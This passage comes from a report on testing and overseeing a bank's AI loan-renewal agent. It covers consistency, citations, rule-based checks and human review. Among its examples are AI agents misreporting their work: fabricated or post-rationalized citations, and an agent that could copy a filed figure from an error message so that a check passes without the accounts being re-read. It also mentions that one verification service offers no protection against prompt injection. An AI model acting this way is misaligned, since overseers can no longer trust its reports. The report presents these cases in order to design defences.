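The more times a bank runs each test case, the less often all the agent's answers will match. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all the answers from k runs will match in 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ of cases, which is 73% with three runs and 43% with eight. The bank can therefore compare two versions on this measure only if it runs each the same number of times.

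### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies only to the model version tested, because an update can change accuracy substantially. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 4% to 11% when Google moved from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon. An update can also improve a model overall while making it worse at something the bank needs. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' general index but lost 14 points on a test of questions about software, where it omitted key facts more often than its predecessor. A similar omission in a loan memo could leave out the auditor's doubts.

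The bank can ask for a fixed version of the model, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their main tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and begun redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The bank should therefore record the model name returned with each reply and hold new renewals if it changes.

It should also record the settings its software actually sends. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs showed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, which should have kept random variation low, but the software had never sent that setting.

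Before accepting a new version, the bank runs a regression test, repeating the old test to see whether anything has got worse. It should compare the two versions file by file. If both misread six income figures, the new version may still have corrected four of the old one's errors and misread four files that the old one got right. Only files where the versions differ show which one is better. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine new errors to one correction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

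Two versions of an agent must be tested on the same files for their scores to be comparable. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. A bank that replaces easy files with harder ones should also run the old version of the agent on the new files, as long as that version is available.

### Who sets the tolerable rate

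The bank has no general standard for deciding whether 3% is acceptable. Khatchadourian's protocol for repeated runs deliberately sets no universal threshold. The agent's developers should not choose the limit, because they want their system to pass, nor should the model's supplier, which does not know the bank's borrowers. The credit department is responsible for the loans, but it also benefits from the time the agent saves.

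A committee responsible for credit risk is probably the best choice to set a limit for each serious kind of error, with a compliance officer to represent borrowers who could lose their credit through an error. As in the injection tests, the committee should set these limits before it sees the results. A separate team should run the test.

The committee needs to know how often the analysts make the same mistakes as the agent. The experts can mark 200 of the analysts' old memos with the same answer key. If they find eight wrong income figures, the agent's six errors look tolerable. But analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another, while one fault in the agent can affect every borrower with the same accounting software, so the committee may reasonably require a lower error rate from the agent.

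The error limit should apply to the top of the confidence interval. If the committee tolerates wrong income figures in up to 5% of memos, an agent that makes 6 errors in 200 files fails, because the true rate could be as high as 6.4%. With 15 errors in 500 files, the observed rate is still 3%, but the interval ends at 4.9%, so the agent passes.

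## Tracing statements to their sources

Accuracy tests show how often the agent misreads an income figure, but not in which memos. To check a particular memo, a credit officer has to compare it with the borrower's file, which may run to hundreds of pages. Source attribution shortens the search by pointing to the evidence for each statement.

### What a citation has to record

A citation to "annual accounts" is of little use if the accounts have forty pages and the borrower sent two versions. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information* recommends citing a section, paragraph or page, and ideally the version of the document that the system used. When the software splits a document into passages, it therefore has to keep the title, identifier, page number and date of last update with each one.

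To trace a calculated figure, a reader also needs its inputs and formula. *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,008 questions about companies' quarterly reports, asks models to include with each answer the paragraphs they used, a short program that performs the calculation, and any financial concept behind it. For the furniture maker, the statement "coverage is 1.05, below the required 1.20" depends on three values.

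| | Operating income | Debt payments | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Annual accounts | Loan system | Loan agreement |
| Version | Second PDF, received 4 March | Live record | As amended last June |
| Place | Page 7, "this year" column | Payments due, next 12 months | Clause 9.2 |
| Retrieved | 11 March, 10:02 | 11 March, 10:03 | 11 March, 10:04 |
| Value | $420,000 | $400,000 | 1.20 |

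The calculation is 420,000 ÷ 400,000 = 1.05. If the agent had used last year's $500,000, the record would show the "last year" column, and the officer could spot the mistake without opening the PDF. The time of retrieval matters most for the loan system, where balances change daily. The software should save the value it received, because an officer who checks the loan system a week later may find a different value. The link should open only for people with permission to view the document.

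Some statements have no source document. For example, a remark that timber prices are rising may come from the model's training. FINOS wants the system to mark such text instead of inventing a citation for it. In a credit memo, an analyst should either find a source for the remark or delete it.

### Three ways to produce citations

**The model writes the citations.** The bank instructs the model to put a passage number after each statement. This is the easiest method, and the Association of Banks in Singapore lists citing sources as an instruction a bank can give a model. But the model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of the memo, so it can cite the wrong passage or make one up. Software can catch invented sources by comparing each citation with the list of documents the agent retrieved, but this check doesn't show whether a real passage supports the statement.

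Adding citations after the answer is finished seems to make little difference to their quality. When GPT-4o cited as it wrote, 47% of the paragraphs it cited were ones that Long and colleagues' experts had also chosen, compared with 49% when it added citations afterwards. The delay made more difference to the programs it wrote for calculations, of which 9% ran successfully when written after the answer and 26% when written with it. Asking models to review their own work did not improve their citations.

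**The system attaches what it retrieved.** Ordinary software lists every passage it placed in the model's input. This guarantees that the passages exist and that the model received them, but it does not show which passage supports which statement, or whether any does. After 25 tool calls, the list could have 60 entries. It would help someone investigating a bad memo, but an officer making a decision would probably ignore it.

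**The model may fill statements only from selected passages.** In the strictest form, the model selects a table cell and ordinary code copies the figure into a fixed sentence, such as "Net operating income was ___." The figure in the memo then always matches the cell, but the model may still select the wrong cell, such as one in last year's column. This match is no longer guaranteed if the model paraphrases a passage.

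Exact quotation can also mislead when it leaves out the surrounding text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several agents search the web and pass material to another agent that assembles the report. In the two systems that extracted quotations, 4% and 6% of the quotations lacked necessary context. They were still far more reliable than one system's summaries of several documents at once, where 62% of the sampled sentences had a fault in their content or citations.

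The loan agent could use all three methods. Code can copy the figures, the memo can quote covenants and the auditor's doubts word for word, and the model can write citations for the rest. The full list of what the agent retrieved belongs in the logs.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well the citations work:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

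citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces both to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. An analyst applies them to a memo sentence by sentence, as in this invented extract.

| Statement | Citations | Citations that help | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating income was $420,000 | Accounts, page 7 | 1 of 1 | Yes |
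| 2. Debt payments are $400,000 a year | Loan system; repayment table in the agreement | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 3. Coverage is 1.05 | Accounts, page 7 | 1 of 1 | No, the debt payments are missing |
| 4. The covenant requires 1.20 | Agreement, clause 9.2; agreement, clause 2.1 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| 5. The borrower has paid on time for three years | Repayment history for the past 12 months | 0 of 1 | No |
| 6. The auditor doubts the value of the stock | None | – | No |
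| 7. The borrower reports a 15% rise in orders | Borrower's email of 3 March | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| 8. The officer may wish to ask about stock levels | None | – | Needs no support |

Six of the eight citations supply at least part of the evidence for their statements, so precision is 75%. Four of the seven statements that need support are fully supported, so recall is 57%. The citation for coverage counts towards precision, but the statement fails on recall because the citation supplies only part of the evidence. A stricter analyst might reject the citation too, so the bank should decide whether partial support counts before it compares two versions of the agent.

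Either measure alone is easy to improve without making the memo better. An agent that cited only the income figure would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 14%. Similarly, in *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI reports on sustainable finance, GPT-5.2 scored relatively well on citation correctness mainly because its reports had fewer references. Leaving the auditor's doubts out of the memo would also raise its recall, from 57% to 67%, so the bank still needs the answer key from its accuracy tests to find what is missing.

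### Automatic support checks

The bank's 400 monthly renewal memos contain 30 statements each, or 12,000 in total, too many for analysts to check by hand. An automatic check splits each memo into statements, fetches the passages each statement cites, and uses a model to judge whether those passages support the statement. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, small models built for this judging task perform as well as large ones at a fraction of the cost.

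The judges make many errors. In a test on 50 sentences, Hirsch and colleagues' judge chose the same one of six labels as humans in 76% of cases. In Long and colleagues' tests on financial answers, GPT-4o's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.81 for numerical correctness, but only 0.63 for whether the evidence supported the claims. A judge may reject a correct income of $420,000 because the table shows "420" and the words "in thousands" are in a heading it did not receive. It may also accept an incorrect income of $500,000 because that figure appears in a different column on the cited page.

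Even a fairly good judge can produce more false warnings than real ones. Suppose 10% of the 12,000 statements lack support, and the judge catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. Each month it will flag 960 unsupported statements and 1,080 sound ones, about 100 warnings per working day. It will also miss 240 unsupported statements. The bank could limit the check to statements that affect the decision, or use code to compare the figures and the judge only for text.

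The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests a simpler tool that measures how similar the output is to its source and flags irrelevant material. The tool should catch a paragraph about the wrong company. It is a poor test of figures, because "coverage is 1.25" and "coverage is 1.05" are almost the same sentence.

### How citations fail

| Failure | Sign | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A dead link or unknown identifier | Compare it with the retrieval list |
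| A real source does not support the statement | The right topic, but no matching figure or date | Read the passage |
| The version is outdated | The document store holds a later one | Compare versions |
| The agent found the passage after writing the answer | The statement stays the same when the passage changes | Alter the passage in a test copy and run the agent again |
| The source is false or planted | It conflicts with records that its author does not control | Compare it with the bank's own data |
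| The statement rests on several documents | A ratio, trend or comparison with one citation | List the inputs it needs |

AI-written reports can cite sources that don't exist or don't support their statements. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by JPMorganChase's AI researchers, describes a report that put the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion. The price was right, but the report cited a press release that had never existed at the address given. Another report said that an investigation into Amazon had closed in February 2024 and cited a real British government page, which gave the date as 3 November. The second mistake takes longer to find because the link works and the page is about the right case.

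An outdated source can pass a support check. If last June's amendment raised the furniture maker's coverage covenant from 1.00 to 1.20 but the search returned the original agreement, the memo would accurately cite a clause that no longer applies and wrongly describe coverage of 1.05 as sufficient. FINOS advises that systems unable to cite the exact version of a source should at least show whether it has changed since it was cited. The bank should also mark replaced agreements in its index so that the agent does not retrieve them as current.

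A citation can support a statement that the agent took from another source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer actually depended on the cited document. For example, the agent might copy $420,000 from a forecast in last year's memo and cite the accounts, which happen to show the same figure. The new memo is correct this time, but copying the forecast will produce a false figure when the forecast is wrong. To test for this, the bank can change the income in a copy of the accounts to $437,000 and run the renewal several times. If the new memo still gives $420,000 and cites the accounts, the agent took the figure from another source.

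This habit, known as post-rationalization, is common. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and one agent's were slightly less faithful.

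Citations cannot expose forged accounts, but naming who wrote each source helps the officer see that only the borrower's email supports the 15% rise in orders. The agent's earlier work also needs a label. In one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the final report sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original documents. Last year's credit memo shows what the bank concluded then, but a statement about this year's income needs to cite this year's accounts.

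### Measured citation accuracy

Several studies have measured how often cited sources support the claims attached to them, mostly for agents that search the web and write long reports. Haque and colleagues had four commercial agents from 2025 write investment reports on 25 large American companies, to match reports by professional analysts. One model extracted about 19 to 27 claims per report, and another compared the claims with the cited pages.

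| Agent | Claims supported | Claims not in the cited source | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

For all four agents, the sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones, which is worrying for a lender. The study offers no fair comparison with people. The professional reports often lacked citations, so a model searched the web for evidence and verified 76% of the claims from one firm. The model classed about 5% as errors, but these often involved rounding or conflicting evidence.

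*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models on general research questions. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures.

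More searching made the citations worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At 30 calls, close to the loan agent's usual 25, the shares were 43% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates do not carry over to the loan agent, which reads a borrower's file instead of the web, but the decline is a reason to write each part of the memo from only the documents that part needs.

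Hirsch and colleagues measured recall on 20 research questions and got 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% for their three systems. They then tested two changes to the best system on 50 questions.

| Version | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 64.5% |
| Exact quotations in place of other agents' notes | 94.1% | 69.7% |
| Instruction not to use uncited information | 91.0% | 69.6% |

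The standard errors on recall were about four percentage points, so the gains of five points are promising but uncertain. A bank could try both changes on its own agent at little expense.

*FinLFQA* is probably the closest match to a loan file, because its models worked from company reports they were given. GPT-4o cited 75% to 78% of the paragraphs that experts considered necessary, but about half of its citations were to other paragraphs. Some of those might still have supported the answer, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others. All of these results come from models that have since been replaced. Some finance tests do not measure citation accuracy at all. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), for example, asked models for sources but did not check them. A bank will therefore have to measure citation precision and recall on its own memos.

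### Whether readers check

Citations may also make a false memo more convincing. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages can create a false sense of trust. Their study had no human participants, so it does not show how often readers open citations or whether doing so changes their beliefs. The worry is plausible, because models in the study nearly always got right the qualities a reader can see at a glance. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends giving users links to the source material and encouraging them to review it, but reports no data on whether they do.

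The bank can measure how often its own officers check citations. The software that displays the memo can record which citations they open and for how long. Because officers can open a page without checking it, the bank should also put a few wrong citations into practice memos and count how many the officers find. If they open 2% of the links and miss most of the planted errors, the bank should not count citations as protection against false statements, however good the links are. Citations would still be useful for automatic checks and for tracing a mistake after someone has noticed it.

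Officers cannot check every citation, because 12,000 a month at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours. FINOS recommends displaying a short extract of the source beside the citation, which saves the reader from opening the document. For the furniture maker, the memo could show the income row with both years' columns, the covenant clause and the auditor's paragraph next to the statements that rely on them. The officer could then spend a minute or two checking the three items most likely to change the decision.

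## Verifying outputs with fixed rules and calculations

A credit officer can spot a misread figure by comparing the memo with the income row, but code can make this comparison for every memo if the bank divides the work between the model and code. The model reads the borrower's documents and fills in fixed fields, such as income, debt payments and the date of the accounts. Code then calculates coverage, compares the inputs with other records, applies the credit policy and holds any memo that fails. The model writes the memo's text, but code inserts the figures so that the summary and the table show the same ratio.

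The bank should write and test this code before any renewal starts, because an agent that wrote a new program for each borrower could make a new mistake each time. FINOS gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes code for a risk calculation and calls a function that does not exist. That program would crash and expose the error, but a program that mistakenly divided by last year's debt payments would run and return a plausible ratio.

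### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Developers can make a model's answers more repeatable by setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token. Small differences in hardware calculations can still change the result. Even if the answers were perfectly repeatable, a model that misread a figure would make the same mistake every time.

A mistake in code also affects every case the code checks. If a programmer enters a minimum ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.25, the check will wrongly approve every borrower whose ratio falls between the two. But a person can read the rule, test it at 1.24, 1.25 and 1.26, and know how it will treat any other ratio. The same tests can't show how a model will treat other ratios, because its answer may change with the borrower's name or the layout of a page.

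### Kinds of check

| Check | In a loan renewal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Income is a dollar amount between zero and $50 million | A wrong figure of a plausible size |
| Recalculation | Income divided by debt payments equals the ratio in the memo | Wrong inputs |
| Reconciliation with the system of record | Debt payments match the loan system | Debts to other lenders |
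| Agreement between documents | Income in the accounts matches the tax return | The same false figure in both |
| Policy rules written as code | Coverage below 1.25 blocks a standard renewal | Exceptions that nobody wrote down |
| Logical proof | The memo's conclusion follows from its stated facts and the policy | False facts |

A system of record is the database that the bank treats as authoritative for a given fact. The loan system is authoritative for the bank's own loans but not for a borrower's other debts. A company that earns $1,260,000 and owes the bank $1,050,000 this year has coverage of 1.20. If it also owes a leasing firm $60,000, its coverage is only 1.14, and checking the figures against the loan system would not reveal the difference.

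### A coverage ratio of 1.40

Another of the bank's borrowers, a printing company with no debts elsewhere, must keep its coverage at 1.25 or above. Its net operating income is $1,260,000 and its debt payments are $1,050,000:

1,260,000 ÷ 1,050,000 = 1.20

The company has therefore broken its covenant, but the agent's draft gives coverage of 1.40 and recommends a standard renewal. The model misread income as $1,470,000, a subtotal that appears in the accounts just above a $210,000 deduction for lease costs. The bank's code runs five checks on the draft.

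| Check | What the code compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $1,470,000 with the permitted range | Pass |
| Change since last year | $1,470,000 with $1,450,000 | Pass |
| Recalculation | 1,470,000 ÷ 1,050,000 with the draft's 1.40 | Pass |
| Covenant rule | 1.40 with the required 1.25 | Pass |
| Filed accounts | $1,470,000 with $1,260,000 | Fail |

Recalculation does not catch the error, because the arithmetic is correct for the wrong income. Comparison with last year is misleading, because the wrong figure is 1% above last year's income and the right one is 13% below it. A rule that held any change of more than 10% would pass the wrong figure and stop the right one.

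Only the comparison with the filed accounts uses an income figure that did not come from the model. In this example, the company files its accounts with a public register as labelled data, and the bank's code reads the income field directly. The four checks that passed are weak evidence of the true income, because they all depend on the same misreading of the PDF.

Suppose a bank produces 400 memos a month and the model misreads the income figure in 3% of them, or 12. The bank then adds a second reading with the same error rate. If the errors are independent, both readings will be wrong in 0.09% of memos, or about four a year. But if a confusing layout causes errors in both readings, the bank could still miss almost all 12 each month. The filed data avoid the layout problem but don't protect against forgery, because the borrower supplied both sets of accounts.

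The code has to allow small differences, because filed accounts may round to the nearest thousand, but the tolerance should be too small to change the covenant result. A 5% tolerance would allow a $63,000 error here, which is more than the $52,500 in additional income the company needs to reach coverage of 1.25. The code should also test the unrounded ratio, since 1.249 fails even though the memo would show it as 1.25.

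An insurance prototype has the same weakness. In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) wrote six of the prototype's ten underwriting rules as hard stops in ordinary code. One stops any application whose driver has two or more major violations in three years. The system enforced every hard stop correctly on 20 invented applications. But the code checks the number of violations that a model extracted from the application, not the driver's official record. If the model extracted zero instead of three, the application would go on to pricing. Singh and Bhowmick plan to connect the rules to verified outside records.

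### Turning the credit policy into code

A rule in code must specify exact fields and thresholds, when it applies, and its exceptions. Much of a credit policy does not fit this form. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against a 50-page lending policy. A model went through the policy's 90 numbered paragraphs five times and extracted 34 to 36 usable rules each time. Many of the other paragraphs define terms or govern internal procedures, so they cannot be checked against an application.

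Erste's prototype also uses a model to apply the rules, so its checks are not deterministic, but it is still useful evidence because it ran on real loan files. It correctly marked 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions in 11 applications. It missed one because the file listed covenants from an earlier loan and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. It identified the other but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the exception. The prototype also found problems that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral.

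The prototype ran 396 rule checks, and 106 gave a result other than "compliant", which is nearly ten findings per application. At that rate, the loan bank would get about 3,850 findings a month. Ordinary renewals should produce fewer, because the tested applications all had known exceptions. Several findings also often concerned the same issue. The share of false alarms is unknown because Voboril and an expert reviewed only selected findings.

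The prototype also marked a rule as "compliant" when it did not apply, for example because the company's assets were below a threshold. A bank should record "not applicable" separately. Otherwise, a misread asset figure could cause the system to skip a rule that does apply and still record "compliant".

A model can instead translate the policy into code once, so that people can review the code before it checks any loans. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on American tax forms. GPT-6 got 66% of returns entirely right when it calculated them itself using web search. It also wrote a program from the forms and instructions, which the system corrected against worked examples, and that program got every return in a separate test right. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) also reports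 better accuracy from translating tax rules into logic in advance.

A perfect test score does not prove that the code is correct. The worked examples that Han and colleagues used for corrections exercised only 44% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take. They also compared 50 calculations written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a human-written reference program and formally proved that 43 gave the same result as the reference for every possible input. Six of the other seven were wrong. In the seventh, the mistake was in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

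A single mistake can also affect many cases. In one program written by GPT-5.5, 91% of the calculated boxes were correct but only 35% of the tax returns were, mainly because the line that calculates refunds was wrong. At a lender, a similar fault would appear as a run of failures among similar borrowers. A rule that wrongly passes everyone is harder to notice, so the lender should regularly test each rule with made-up cases that it should reject.

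If the bank has no worked examples, it can check a rule's translation into logic by translating the logic back into English and then into logic again. A solver can determine whether the two logical versions mean the same thing. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on two Texas legal codes. Rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. A failure is a good reason for a person to examine the rule, but a pass is weaker evidence that the logic is faithful to the rule, because the same misunderstanding can be repeated in each translation.

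### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Checking whether a sentence such as "the company qualifies for a standard renewal" follows from the policy takes more than comparing numbers. Amazon designed its Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, for statements like this.

Models first translate a policy document into variables and logical rules. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a loan above 500,000 requires a co-signer. The loan bank might have a rule that a borrower qualifies for a standard renewal if its coverage is at least 1.25 and it has missed no payments. Staff can read the rules in structured English, trace them to the source document, and correct them.

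When the agent writes an answer, several models separately translate it into premises, such as "coverage = 1.40", and a claim, such as "qualifies". If too few models agree, the service reports the translation as ambiguous. Otherwise, a solver checks whether the claim can be false when the rules and premises are true. If it can't be false, the result is "valid". If it must be false, the result is "invalid". If it could be true or false, for example because the memo does not mention missed payments, the result is "satisfiable" and the service gives an example of each.

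A solver can find possibilities that a model overlooks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a park with complicated ticket prices. A pensioner has $35.40, and a chatbot says this is not enough. Two Claude models agreed with the chatbot because the normal senior price is $35.75. The solver found that buying discounted credits brings the total down to about $35.34, even though it reduces the senior discount.

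However, the proof depends on the facts in the answer. If the printing company's memo says that coverage is 1.40 and that the company has missed no payments, the service can use valid logic to reach the false conclusion that the company qualifies. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service validates whatever text it receives and does not protect against prompt injection. The service also returns findings without blocking anything, so the bank's own software has to hold the memo.

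### What the 99% figure means

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) could give the impression that 99% of the service's verdicts are right. An and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon, report a narrower measure called soundness:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals ÷ all decisions

The test covered 563 questions and answers about policy documents, each checked three times. The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A system that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness. Only 42.4% of the service's decisions were right overall, because it withheld approval from most of the correct answers.

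| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations that agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Three model judges that agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

Amazon's checks wrongly approved fewer answers than the model judges did, but much of the difference came from approving fewer answers overall. If 380 of the loan agent's 400 monthly memos reached the right conclusion, then at the rates in the table, the strictest version would approve about 57 of those and leave about 343 memos for analysts. This version would probably do better with a carefully checked policy. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, the share of correct answers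 approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. That test had only 62 cases, and the team had used many of them while correcting the rules.

The main test set is not public, and the researchers created its errors by altering correct answers, so these errors may differ from those a model makes on its own. The tax studies provide outside evidence for the general method but did not test Amazon's service.

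Published accounts of uses in finance give more detail on speed than on accuracy. *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, an article by Amazon staff reposted by HKU SPACE, describes forecasting software for the finance department of the carmaker Lucid Motors. The software uses the checks to test forecasts against financial rules. Forecasts that took weeks now take less than a minute, but the article gives no error rate. It also mentions insurers that use the checks in customer chatbots, without naming the insurers or giving results. Erste's prototype is therefore more informative for a lender, even though it covers only 11 applications and uses a different method.

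### Exceptions, judgement and upkeep

Policies often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. The airline's policy ruled out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage allowed them for passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned both statements into absolute rules, so the service labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible". A credit policy might similarly allow coverage below 1.25 if a parent company guarantees the loan. If the code lacks that exception, analysts will keep overriding the rule for the same reason, and the bank should then correct the code.

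Some questions have no suitable rule. Code can confirm that the memo has a section on management, but not that the owner's son is ready to run the company. Singh and Bhowmick's system decided only 70% of its 20 scenarios correctly, and most of its errors involved softer judgements. Replacing "capable management" with "a director in post for three years" would make the rule easy to check but change its meaning. If experienced officers reject a group of memos that pass every rule, the rules may have this problem. The bank should leave such questions to people and have the code confirm only that someone has answered them.

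Rules also go out of date. Between the 2024 and 2025 tax years, the main program in OpenTaxSolver, the free tax software that Han and colleagues used for their worked examples, grew from 14,114 to 16,060 lines. Loan policies change less, but a covenant amendment can leave the code testing for 1.20 when the agreement now requires 1.25. If the agent also retrieves the old agreement, the check won't reveal the error. Each rule should have an owner, a source paragraph and a start date, and a change to the source should trigger a review of the code and its tests. The article on HKU SPACE's site describes a system in which a model detects changes on regulators' websites and software then updates the rules. A bank should have a person approve these updates, because a misreading could change the standard for every loan.

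### When a check fails

The bank should not count a check as passed if it could not run. If the register does not yet have the printing company's latest accounts, the memo should list the income as unconfirmed, and an analyst should find another source.

The agent can correct a badly formatted date itself, but it should not settle a conflict over income. If the error message gives the filed figure, the agent may copy $1,260,000 into the memo without looking at the accounts again. The two figures would then match, but this would no longer be evidence that the agent had read the accounts correctly. The code should instead hold the memo and the proposed limit, and show an analyst the two figures with their sources. After the analyst corrects the income, the code should recalculate everything that depends on it and run all the checks again.

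Automatic retries need a limit as well. An and colleagues let a model revise answers about six businesses' policies using feedback from Amazon's checks. The share of answers that passed rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Many answers probably improved, but the same checks guided the revisions and graded them, so some answers may have passed only because the rules had gaps. Singh and Bhowmick's system allows one automatic retry when its compliance results conflict, then sends the case to a person. For the printing company, a retry would be pointless, because the analyst only needs to open the accounts and read one more line.

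## Reviewing outputs before they are used

Code caught the printing company's false income by comparing it with a filed figure. There is no similar reference for checking whether a memo omits the auditor's doubts about the furniture maker's stock, or whether a proposed limit is unwise. To catch those errors, the bank needs a person, a model judge or both to review the output.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

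### How many outputs to review

The bank has a chance to stop every error only if it reviews every output before use. This suits irreversible actions, and the loan bank already does it for credit limits, since an officer decides each one.

A risk threshold saves time by sending only some outputs to a reviewer. The bank might choose loans above $1 million, borrowers whose coverage is close to the covenant, and memos that failed a check. But an error can also make a loan look less risky than it is. The printing company's false coverage of 1.40 was well above its covenant of 1.25, so its memo would not have gone to a reviewer. A threshold should therefore use the bank's own records where it can, and reviewers should also read a random sample of the memos that fall below it.

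Reviewing only some outputs could save a lot of work, but the amount is hard to predict. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) assessed about 7,000 automated checks of fields in 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no manual review because they were either correct or obviously wrong. A bank can skip that share of reviews only if its software can identify those checks in advance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

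The third choice is to release everything and review a sample afterwards. If 5% of memos contain a material error, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At an error rate of 2%, the chance falls to 70%. The bank can use the sample to estimate how common errors are, but only after the faulty memos have taken effect. Sampling is therefore best for work that is easy to correct, such as standard requests for missing papers.

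### What a reviewer needs

The officer who reviews the furniture maker's memo needs more than the memo.

| On the screen | For the furniture maker |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Renew the $2 million line for a year |
| Evidence | The income row for both years, the covenant clause, the auditor's paragraph |
| Failed checks | Coverage of 1.05 is below 1.20; no record confirms the debts to other lenders |
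| Alternatives | A smaller line, a guarantee from the owner, a one-year waiver of the covenant, no renewal |

Reviewers who see the agent's own account of its steps may accept a wrong answer because the process seems reasonable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check the finished work of an agent that uses the web. In one of its three studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

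The team then built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged some answers with the old screen and some with the new one. They were right 73% of the time with the old screen and 77% with the new, a difference that doesn't mean much with so few people. They found errors faster with the new screen, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 on the old screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements marked as completed, sometimes mistakenly, contributed to this. A credit memo should therefore show failed and missing checks more prominently than passed ones.

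*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. The officer could therefore read the evidence and record a provisional view before the software shows the agent's recommendation.

Giving reviewers the reasons for an output can help when those reasons can be tested. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators received recommendations from an accurate algorithm. Some could also see the main factors behind each recommendation. Those who could did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree because they could spot factors that contradicted one another. They rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly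 more risky ones, although disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off. A reviewer should have a formal right to refuse, change or replace an output, and the firm must be willing to accept the consequences, which for the loan bank might be a late renewal and an annoyed client.

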